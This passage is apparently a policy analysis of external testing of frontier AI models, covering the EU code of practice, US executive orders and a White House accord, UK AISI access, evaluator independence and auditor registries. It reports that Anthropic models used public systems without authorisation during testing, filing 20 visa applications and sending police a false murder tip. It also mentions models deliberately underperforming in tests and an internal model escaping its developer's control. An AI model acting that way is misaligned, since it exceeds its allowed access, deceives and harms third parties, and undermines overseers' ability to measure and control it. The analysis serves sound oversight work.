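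Halden begins by comparing the two models. The older one, H4, must be a *safe reference model*. It qualifies easily, even if no outsider has ever tested it, because it was on the market before the code was published, Halden built it and so knows how it works, and Halden has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

Halden then runs short benchmarks for each risk. On hacking, H5 scores much higher than H4, so Halden needs an external evaluator. On manipulation, the two models score about the same and Halden foresees no new way for the model to cause harm, so it claims the exemption. On biology, both models answer 98% of the questions correctly. H5 may be far more capable than H4, but the test is too easy to measure the difference. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, and this one probably doesn't qualify. But Halden makes that judgement first, and the AI Office can question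 it only after reading the justification in Halden's *Model Report*, the document in which a signatory explains its risk assessment.

The larger problem appears over several releases. Once H5 has completed Halden's risk assessment and the AI Office has received the Model Report, H5 can serve as the reference for H6, and H6 for H7. Halden may disregard a minor gain at each step. If ten successive models each scored 2% higher than the one before, the tenth would score about 22% higher than H4, and Halden might never have hired an evaluator for that risk. The safety margins and the general bar on material increases in risk make such a build-up harder, but the exemption does not require Halden to assess the cumulative change. The drafters could solve the problem by requiring every comparison to use the last model that external evaluators had tested.

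The exemption is still worth keeping. Companies release many smaller and cheaper versions of existing models, and qualified evaluators have better uses for their time than retesting each one.

For hacking, Halden publishes a call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days and closes two weeks before the planned release. Three organisations reply. One has poor information security, another refuses a contract that would forbid it from publishing anything, and the third is well qualified but busy until June. Halden has therefore failed to appoint an evaluator. The exemption does not depend on why the search failed, and it does not require Halden to wait until June.

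The AI Office would have a good answer to this, because the code calls for "early" efforts, and a search that ends two weeks before release can't be early if the test takes four weeks. Halden's ban on publication is harder to challenge, because the code does not set contract terms. In their notes to the third draft, the drafters even confirmed that a company could reject an evaluator who would not protect its secrets, although it might then have no evaluator. Halden can describe its ban as confidentiality, even though a ban on publishing anything goes well beyond protecting secrets.

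Because Halden failed to find an evaluator, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it writes itself. It could widen its safety margin slightly, record the change, and release H5 on time. A tighter clause would make the company publish the terms it had offered evaluators, and would let the AI Office name one if the search failed. The drafters moved away from giving the AI Office a role, but an evaluator of last resort would remove the main excuse for releasing an untested model.

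Halden still decides whether to release H5 after the external test is complete. It must explain in its Model Report whether and how the evaluators' findings informed that decision, but it may disagree with them. If Halden decides that a flaw makes the risk unacceptable, it must fix the flaw and analyse the risk again, which arguably means another external test. It can go ahead with the release if it decides that the flaw is tolerable.

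Halden could also keep H5 for its own researchers. The full assessment, including the external tests, is due before a model goes on the market. Until then, the code requires continuous but lighter testing, which Halden's own staff can do. If H5 stayed inside the company for a year, it could speed up Halden's research or escape Halden's control before any outsider had examined it.

Despite these exemptions, a company that releases a clearly stronger model and starts its search early enough will need an outside evaluator. The exemptions mainly help a company that is short of time or can divide a large improvement into small ones.

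### Three ways to word a requirement

Halden's options depend heavily on words such as "adequate", "early" and "state of the art". The drafters used numbers in some places and could have used them for these terms too.

A *fixed technical rule* is easy to check, but it lasts only as long as the facts behind it hold. The code calls for companies to encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security, which will probably be sound for many years. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that threshold is already becoming outdated. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters noted that the threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed and could cover hundreds within a few years. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies. The 20 business days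 for an evaluation may also become too short, because a model that works alone on a task for days takes longer to test than one that answers questions.

*Outcome-based wording* states a result and leaves the method open, for instance by requiring the company to give evaluators "adequate" time or keep risk "acceptable". Nobody has to amend such a clause when testing methods improve. But the company and the regulator can disagree about whether the company has achieved the result, and the company acts on its own view first. The law firm Paul, Weiss found in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters of the final code had cut back the detail on risk frameworks in favour of general principles, and that companies lacked clarity as a result.

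A *state of the art clause* raises the required standard as knowledge advances, so a drafter in 2025 doesn't need to know the best test of 2028. Germany has long used such clauses. In 1978 its Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nuclear licensing law that tied safety precautions to the current state of science and technology, reasoning that fixing the precautions in the statute would hold safety back. Samwald and colleagues use a similarly demanding definition of the state of the art: the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

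In AI, much of the forefront is inside the companies being regulated. If one of them finds a better way to detect that a model is deliberately underperforming in a test, and keeps the method secret, its competitors can't adopt it and the AI Office may not know it exists. A company could then sincerely claim to be at the forefront while using a method that a rival had abandoned. The AI Office could reduce this problem by publishing a short list of methods it regards as current. The list would go out of date quickly, but the Office could easily update it every few months.

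The chapter's security rules show a better way to combine these approaches. Each rule states an objective and then a default way to meet it. To prevent people from copying unreleased weights, for example, a company should control access to every device that holds them and set up alerts for copying. A company may use other means if they achieve the objective and it justifies them in its Model Report.

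Appendix 3.5 would be stronger if it set an objective and a default way to meet it. The objective could be that someone outside the company's control has seriously tried to find dangerous capabilities before release. The default could be a public call for testers three months ahead, followed by at least 20 business days of testing. A company that departed from the default would have to show how it had otherwise met the objective, and a lack of suitable applicants would not excuse it from doing so.

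### Britain's approved codes

Britain has given a similar structure legal force. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, can approve a code of practice with the consent of the Secretary of State. Under section 17, breaking the code is not in itself an offence. But if an employer is prosecuted and departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must take the point as proved unless the employer shows that it met the legal duty in some other way.

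Suppose a hotel guest catches Legionnaires' disease from a shower. The approved code on legionella, the bacterium responsible, expects the hotel to have a written scheme for controlling the risk. If a prosecutor proves that the hotel had no such scheme, the hotel must satisfy the court that it controlled the risk properly by other means. The hotel knows what it did about its own pipes and can produce the evidence more easily than the prosecutor, which helps justify placing this burden on a criminal defendant.

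An AI developer is in the same position, since it holds nearly all the records of its own testing. Under a British-style code, if Halden released H5 without an external evaluation, the regulator would only have to prove that no outsider had tested the model. Halden would then have to prove that its internal tests satisfied the statute.

The EU's arrangement resembles the British one in that a company that doesn't sign the code also has to show that its own methods are adequate. But a British approved code applies to every employer with the relevant duty, whether or not the employer agreed to it, and the regulator can revise it without asking employers to sign anything. The EU code binds only the companies that sign it, and they would have to sign any updated version.

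The British rule works only if the code is specific. A court can easily decide whether a hotel had a written scheme, but it would struggle to decide whether an evaluation fell short of the "state of the art", and would need experts from both sides before the burden of proof could shift. A country that wants to copy section 17 for AI should therefore keep that term out of the provisions that shift the burden, and base them on plain facts such as the date of the search, the length of the test and the name of the evaluator.

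It should also ensure that the regulator accepts alternatives in practice, or the code would become the "disguised" legislation that the House of Lords committee objects to.

### Who has signed, and what they have done

The European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight companies, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The lists do not include reasons for the changes. The departures probably matter little for external testing, because none of the eight is a leading developer, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI remained. xAI is still bound only by the safety chapter. The notable absentees are Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

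There is little public evidence of how signatories apply Appendix 3.5. The best evidence would be in their Model Reports, which go to the AI Office confidentially. Some of the outside work that companies have disclosed looks like what the appendix requires. When the UK AI Security Institute broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it did the kind of adversarial testing that the chapter describes, although it could not check the final version. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, but reviewing an argument would not satisfy the duty by itself. OpenAI's contracts with four evaluators in November 2026 could cover much of what the appendix requires, depending on which risks the evaluators test and when.

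It is hard to know how much of this is due to the code. METR and the British institute were testing models by agreement with developers before it existed. The code's effect would be clearer if a company started using outside evaluators for the first time after signing, or had to defend a claim to an exemption. There has been little time for such a dispute. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could not enforce the rules for new models until August 2026 and cannot enforce them for models already on the market until August 2027.

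As of September 2026, the Commission was still offering the July 2025 version of the code. The AI Office published a newer code in June 2026, but it covers the labelling of AI-generated content, as Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models looked distant, because the Commission had not asked a standards organisation to start work on one while the AI Office was preparing the labelling code. For now, signatories settle questions of interpretation in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs.

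The safety chapter's drafters recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first one in mid-2027. They also wanted the Commission to be able, in very rare cases, to make emergency updates that take effect immediately. Since signatories can refuse a new version, the Commission would have to ask them to accept a narrow emergency procedure in advance, perhaps limited to urgent testing and security measures that expire after a few months.

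## Using executive orders and voluntary agreements in place of legislation

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law requiring developers to submit AI models for testing before release, yet officials in both countries test such models. A US president can't impose this requirement by executive order alone, because he needs a statute to bind private companies. Without new legislation, a government can direct its own staff, offer companies incentives, and put pressure on them.

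Government testing can be valuable to developers. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules argues that the US government has classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing that no private company can replicate. A developer can't easily find out alone whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. That probably helped persuade Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to sign the testing agreements that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May.

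### The June order

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to produce classified benchmarks for measuring how well a model can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers "would be able to" ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" to receive it early.

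This wording leaves the decision to the developer. A company that offers its model for two days has used the framework as fully as one that offers it for 30. Because the 30 days are a maximum, they protect companies from a long review but don't guarantee the government an adequate one. Some industry officials had pushed for a maximum of 14 days, according to BGR Group.

In the text printed in the Federal Register, the order's 30-day period for government access comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners". The period is often described as coming before public release, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes it more loosely as 30 days before a company releases a model "more widely". If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could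 have it from 1 September, two months before the public launch. But if the company releases the model straight to the public, the order doesn't specify when the government's period should begin. The wording "before anyone outside the company receives the model" would have covered both cases.

The benchmarks are also narrow. The order's wording would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. Officials may have noticed this, because the framework they later wrote reportedly refers to national security risks in general.

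### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

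The Next Web points out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. Keeping the benchmarks secret is reasonable, but publishing the definition of a covered model or the confidentiality terms seems much less likely to do damage.

The best public account of the framework's contents comes from people familiar with the briefing, cited alongside other press reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though one source told Nolan that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model as close to its launch version as possible. Several officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review, during which the model stays in a high-security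 environment with detailed access logs.

Asking for a nearly finished model is sensible because testers are then less likely to miss the final configuration, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But if officials find a serious flaw in the last week before release, the company must choose between a delay and a hurried repair.

A more surprising term would limit employees' access to the model during the review, which Nolan reads as a restriction on the company's own staff. If she is right, the framework goes further here than the EU's code of practice, which lets a company use an unreleased model internally before any outsider has examined it. But her reading rests on one reported phrase, and the restriction would last at most 30 days.

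The framework appears to leave out *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached the Chinese models anyway. American companies that publish weights complain that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. Semafor adds that companies outside the briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in, because they would not have read the terms.

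The secrecy drew criticism from both supporters and opponents of stricter regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration is regulating too heavily, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Despite the order's disclaimer about licensing, the arrangement could work that way in practice if companies that decline a review suffer for it in some other way. Outsiders cannot rule this out while the terms are secret.

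### The accord and its verbs

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. It describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, for instance for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
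- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the response.

This structure would be familiar to many banks. The National Law Review argues that it is appealing because a duty to have controls and let outsiders test them may stay relevant longer than a rule on how to build a model. The accord does not specify what the auditor should check, who qualifies as independent, or whether anyone may read the report.

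A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding conditions on foreign takeovers, examines the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The official would strike both "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. A company with no auditor could still believe it should have one. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to "meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices.

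The companies that signed President Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023 agreed to firmer wording, "Commit to internal and external red-teaming" (adversarial testing). According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they intended the promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. On external testing, the executive standard of 2026 is weaker than that of 2023, although models have become far more capable.

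### A duty announced by press statement

Ten days after the signing, officials claimed much more than the accord's text supports. Anthropic had told the government that its models had used public systems without authorisation during testing. According to a State Department official, one of them had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

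The statement referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the developers, presumably the accord. But none of the four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government, and the statement named no penalty for failing to report. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Legally, it looks like a strongly worded request. A company would still be rash to ignore it, because the Force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates developers, and the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which buys from them. Both can put pressure on a developer by other means.

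### The December deadlines

On 3 December, the Force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced dates for several of the steps. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That is fair for some of the promises, but the wording Reuters reported shows how much they vary.

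| Text | Operative words | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments, external testing | "Commit to" | Releasing a covered model that no outsider had tested |
| June 2026 order, early access | "would be able to" | Nothing; a developer may decline |
| Accord, four layers | "believe each company should" | Nothing, since the words state an opinion |
| Accord, meetings on standards | "will meet regularly" | Ceasing to meet |
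| December, external auditor | agreed to "hire" one by 31 December 2026 | Having no auditor on 1 January |
| December, process for internal controls | agreed to announce it by 31 December 2026 | Making no announcement |
| December, minimum internal standards | "committed to having in place" by 31 January 2027 | Having no standards on 1 February |
| December, board committee review | "will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 | Not trying |

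The promise to hire an auditor is the most useful of these because it specifies an act and a date, but outsiders can check it only if the company identifies the auditor and describes the job. The job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, whereas the December wording has the auditor "monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous testing of the models. A company could hire a firm for either task and claim to have complied.

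The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company should have its auditor in place a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The board committee should review compliance by the day the standards are due, so its first review could concern rules written that week. Starting early might help if the auditors influence the standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later judge its own work.

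The dates may have more to do with the Force's timetable. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, shortly after the last of the companies' deadlines. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The companies' performance by the end of January will be the first evidence of whether it makes sense to do so yet.

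### Britain's access and the White House

AISI's voluntary arrangement with developers is simpler. It is not based on an order or published framework, and for most of the institute's existence it required only the developer's consent.

In September 2026, access to new models turned out to depend also on the White House. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure, according to a later Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. The Indian Express says the administration "asked" the companies, and that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. However, AISI published a letter stating that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model.

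It may have made little difference whether officials made a request or gave an instruction. The June order gives them no power to stop a company from sharing a model with an ally, though export control law might. But a company that depends on the US government's goodwill has little reason to challenge officials' authority on behalf of a foreign laboratory. Earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

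A more charitable explanation is that the September instruction simply applied the sequence in the June order, under which the US government sees a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" do. This assumes that US officials regarded AISI as one of those partners. British officials might not have been able to tell, because the framework's text was not public and, when it was finished in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government counted as a trusted partner.

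On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's report treats this as a reversal of the American policy, which Narayan partly credited to a recent summit with King Charles III. The announcement does not by itself confirm a reversal, because Gemini was the only model Narayan named, and Google was not one of the two companies that officials had reportedly told to hold back. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

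A British statute would only partly solve this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a developer that wanted British customers a reason to press Washington for permission. But the developer could instead delay the British release or skip it, and Parliament can't override an American ban on sending the model to Britain. A more direct remedy is a written agreement between the two governments that names AISI as a trusted partner and requires notice, perhaps 60 days, before either side can suspend AISI's access. It might not bind a determined president, but it would make an unexplained suspension more embarrassing.

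### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have promised more than either government asked of them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to hosting *embedded* third-party evaluators. They would presumably work inside the company for long periods, and so see how it makes decisions as well as what its models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The accord, which both companies signed 17 days later, calls for an external auditor but does not require anyone to be embedded.

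OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators are the clearest sign of progress and offer much of what an embedded evaluator would need. But the access depends on the evaluation, which suggests a series of projects rather than a permanent placement. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research predates Amodei's essay, so it can't be a result of his pledge. A fair test for Anthropic is whether it names its embedded evaluators and publishes what they may see and what they may say afterwards.

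Amodei also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, which is legally riskier than hosting an evaluator because each company can host one alone. Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, and warns that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. Those meetings are the only thing the accord says the companies *will* do.

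### How well the voluntary route has worked

The clearest advantage of executive orders and voluntary agreements is speed. Officials wrote the testing framework in 60 days, and the auditors' deadline falls about three months after the companies signed the accord. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, and an auditor who starts a year earlier could find problems in models that will be obsolete by then. But the companies could promise so quickly partly because their promises left hard questions unsettled, such as what access an auditor gets. If each company settles these questions in a private contract, the terms may favour the company.

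One argument for voluntary cooperation is that developers will show more to a partner than to an adversary. OpenAI's November agreements support this, since they give outsiders deeper access than any American statute does. So does Anthropic's report of the visa applications, made before the Force declared reporting compulsory. The public rebuke that followed may have led other developers to report quickly, or to report less. Cooperation also favours companies already involved in the discussions. Only a handful of firms heard the August briefing, and smaller developers worry that the terms will entrench their larger competitors.

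The adaptability of executive action is both useful and risky. The administration could respond to the visa incident within a day of Anthropic's report to the State Department, when a legislature would have taken months. It could also interrupt and restore AISI's access without a vote, a published reason or a right of appeal. Nobody has found a way to give an executive the first ability without the second, and an executive standard lacks the statutory minimum that would limit the damage.

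The lack of penalties is a serious weakness, but a voluntary promise can acquire some legal force once a company makes a factual claim about it. American consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving the public. A company that announced an independent audit which never took place could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, whereas one that said only that it believed in audits would be safe. The drafters of the next version of the accord should therefore ask for statements specific enough to be proved false. The accord could say, for example, "By 31 December each signatory will appoint an external auditor and publish the auditor's name, the systems it may examine and any limits on what it may report." Companies could agree to this without a statute, and journalists could check compliance on 1 January.

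CFIUS uses a stronger version of the same approach. Like the White House, it negotiates terms with individual companies, but a statute requires its agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Companies accept them because the committee can otherwise obstruct a deal they want. Congress could copy this for AI without writing technical rules, by letting an agency enforce whatever testing commitments a developer signs. On its own, that would encourage developers to sign nothing, or to insist on more hedges such as "believe". It would work better if signing were a condition of something valuable, such as selling models to the federal government.

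## Choosing evaluators: competence, independence and security vetting

The White House accord leaves its signatories to judge whether an auditor is independent. The EU has more detailed rules for the outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models on the European Commission's behalf. Article 92 of the consolidated AI Act requires them to meet the criteria for the Act's scientific panel, which include expertise in AI and independence from any provider. Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out how the Commission selects them.

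### How the Commission chooses

The Commission can appoint experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of suitable applicants, from which it can later choose without another competition. It can appoint a member of the scientific panel directly. Or it can run a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules. The standing list is probably the most useful in an emergency, because officials can vet people before they need them.

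To assess an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over "at least the 12 months" before the evaluation, so it may look back further. The Commission must take into account earlier evaluations the expert did for it, but the article doesn't specify whether these count for or against the expert. Repeat work shows a track record, but an expert who depends on Commission contracts may hesitate to clear a model that officials suspect.

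Each appointed expert makes a declaration of interest covering anything that could compromise their independence, or reasonably appear to, including the relevant circumstances of close relatives.

The Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or "has access to" them. The second option helps small firms, which could work in a secure room run by someone else. The article sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require background checks. That is probably fine for an evaluator who only sends questions to a model. But someone who handles model weights is an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, so the Commission should use the criteria in its calls to require background checks on anyone in that role.

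### A contract with a rival

Suppose the Commission decides in late 2027 to evaluate whether H5, the model from the imagined company Halden, could help someone make biological weapons. Ines Marek runs a firm of four specialists who test models for this risk. Eight months earlier, Halden's rival Corvane paid the firm €200,000, about a quarter of the firm's income that year, to test one of Corvane's models.

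The contract falls within the 12 months, and the rule covers contracts with any provider, so the Commission must weigh it. But Article 3 doesn't exclude evaluators for past contracts, so the Commission has to judge whether Marek is independent now. It would want to know whether Corvane has offered her more work, and whether the old contract still limits what she may report. She might be harsh on H5 to please Corvane, or lenient in the hope of future work from Halden. If the job is finished, the fee didn't depend on the result and no further work is planned, the Commission could reasonably appoint her.

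An ongoing contract would be much harder to accept, because the Act requires independence from any provider and Article 3 requires the expert to stay independent throughout the appointment. If Corvane's contract had ended 13 months earlier, the Commission could consider it but would not have to.

Halden can't veto Marek's appointment, but it may send the Commission reasoned observations that she fails the Act's criteria. The Commission may end her appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally" show this. (The clause on termination cites the wrong paragraph for the observations, but a court would probably overlook the error.) Proof that Corvane was secretly still paying her would probably be enough, while a contract that the Commission has already considered is unlikely to be. The Commission may also dismiss her if a change in her circumstances puts her independence in serious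 doubt, or if she stops protecting confidential information properly.

Halden can object to an expert only after the Commission has appointed her, and the article doesn't make the Commission wait for objections before the test begins. Marek could have seen Halden's secrets before anyone read a good argument against her. A pause of five working days between naming an expert and giving her access would solve this, with an exception for emergencies.

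Article 3 also has no rule about what Marek does after the evaluation, so she could sign a large contract with Halden a month later. The same regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's confidential file on behalf of an accused provider. If one of them takes a job with that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, that person and the provider must tell the Commission. It would be easy to extend this duty to evaluators and to cover contracts as well as jobs.

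### The scientific panel

The panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, which may lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. During their term, members may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes members' names, CVs and declarations of interest. Members must also follow the EU's rules on classified and sensitive information.

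Marek could join the panel as soon as Corvane's contract ended, but for two years she would have to turn down most of the work her firm depends on. The panel pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests. These terms suit a salaried professor better than an evaluator who relies on client work.

The panel must also be geographically balanced. If suitable candidates apply, it includes one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. In its call for applications, the European Commission (2025) decided to fill all 60 places, leaving at most 12 for people from elsewhere, including American and British specialists. Articles 3 and 4 set no nationality quota for the other two routes, so the Commission can use those to find skills the panel lacks. In its announcement, the Commission asked panel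 applicants for a PhD or equivalent experience.

A panel member could help write an alert about H5 and then be appointed to evaluate it. The 2025 regulation only partly deals with this. It requires the Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise the member's current panel work and, if so, to reassign the panel work, but it does not require a check on whether the panel work would compromise the evaluation. The Commission should avoid appointing anyone who drafted the alert.

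### California's registry

California regulates auditors who work for developers. The Act reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) became law in September. From 1 January 2029, it allows only registered auditors to offer or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must provide contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure naming the standards it applies. There is no exam, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

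Registered auditors must avoid any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not audit their own work. They may not staff an audit with anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Marek's contract with Corvane would not bar her from auditing Halden under this rule, which covers only former employees of Halden.

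An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final Act bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company days after completing a favourable report.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards. This seems reasonable for independence, where accountants have long experience, but more doubtful for competence, because an accountancy licence is no evidence that someone can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. The profession's rules require competence for each job, but the state will depend on the California Board of Accountancy to investigate when a firm overestimates its competence.

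Citizen Portal reports that a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging auditors. The criticism is fair, although the Chamber speaks for companies that might face audits. The Act directs auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent" that they are available. It also lets the state's Government Operations Agency adopt further professional standards, which the agency has until 2029 to write.

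Cost could also be a problem. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that but many small evaluators could not, so the legislature may need to subsidise the registry.

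| Question | Commission's evaluators | Scientific panel | California's auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past work for the company under test | Commission weighs contracts over at least 12 months | Members declare relevant interests | 12-month wait for some former employees; general test for other ties |
| Past work for a rival | Same as above | Same as above | General test only |
| Ties during the work | Expert must stay independent | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence | No interest that would impair independence; no seeking a job with the company |
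| Later jobs | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Public declaration of interests | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Information security | Commission assesses it, with no fixed minimum | EU rules on classified and sensitive information | No requirement |

### Approving an organisation, a person or a project

Accrediting an organisation works well for things that change slowly, such as secure premises, insurance and policies on conflicts of interest. California is also trying this approach, and its governor has signed SB 813 along with AB 1405, according to CIO Dive. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 describes a state commission that would set criteria for designating qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". The drawback is that staff can leave. If the only virologist in an accredited firm resigns, the firm keeps its accreditation but can no longer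 do a serious biology test.

Approving individuals makes sense where one person could do great harm with the access. A British minister who authorises someone to create illegal images during a test will want to know exactly who that person is. But personal approval does not fix poor information security, since a trustworthy expert may still keep secrets on an insecure laptop.

A project approval lets an official consider the model, the test and the evaluator's conflicts of interest together. These conflicts usually depend on the project. Marek may be a good choice to test Halden's model but a bad choice to review the tests she ran for Corvane. Project approvals cause delay, however, because every new test needs a decision.

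Britain requires separate licences for the establishment, the researcher and the project in animal experiments. Requiring all three would be excessive for AI tests through an ordinary interface, but sensible for work with model weights or dangerous biology. The Commission could get most of the benefit of this system by vetting organisations and their lead staff when they join its standing list of evaluators, then checking for conflicts of interest before each evaluation.

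### Who pays the auditor

Developers covered by the Illinois audit law hire their own auditors, and under California's Act reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. The best evidence on whether this arrangement distorts results comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

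Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

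The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

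Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due simply to more honest firms joining the experiment. The regulator later adopted random assignment (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*) and a predetermined fee (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*).

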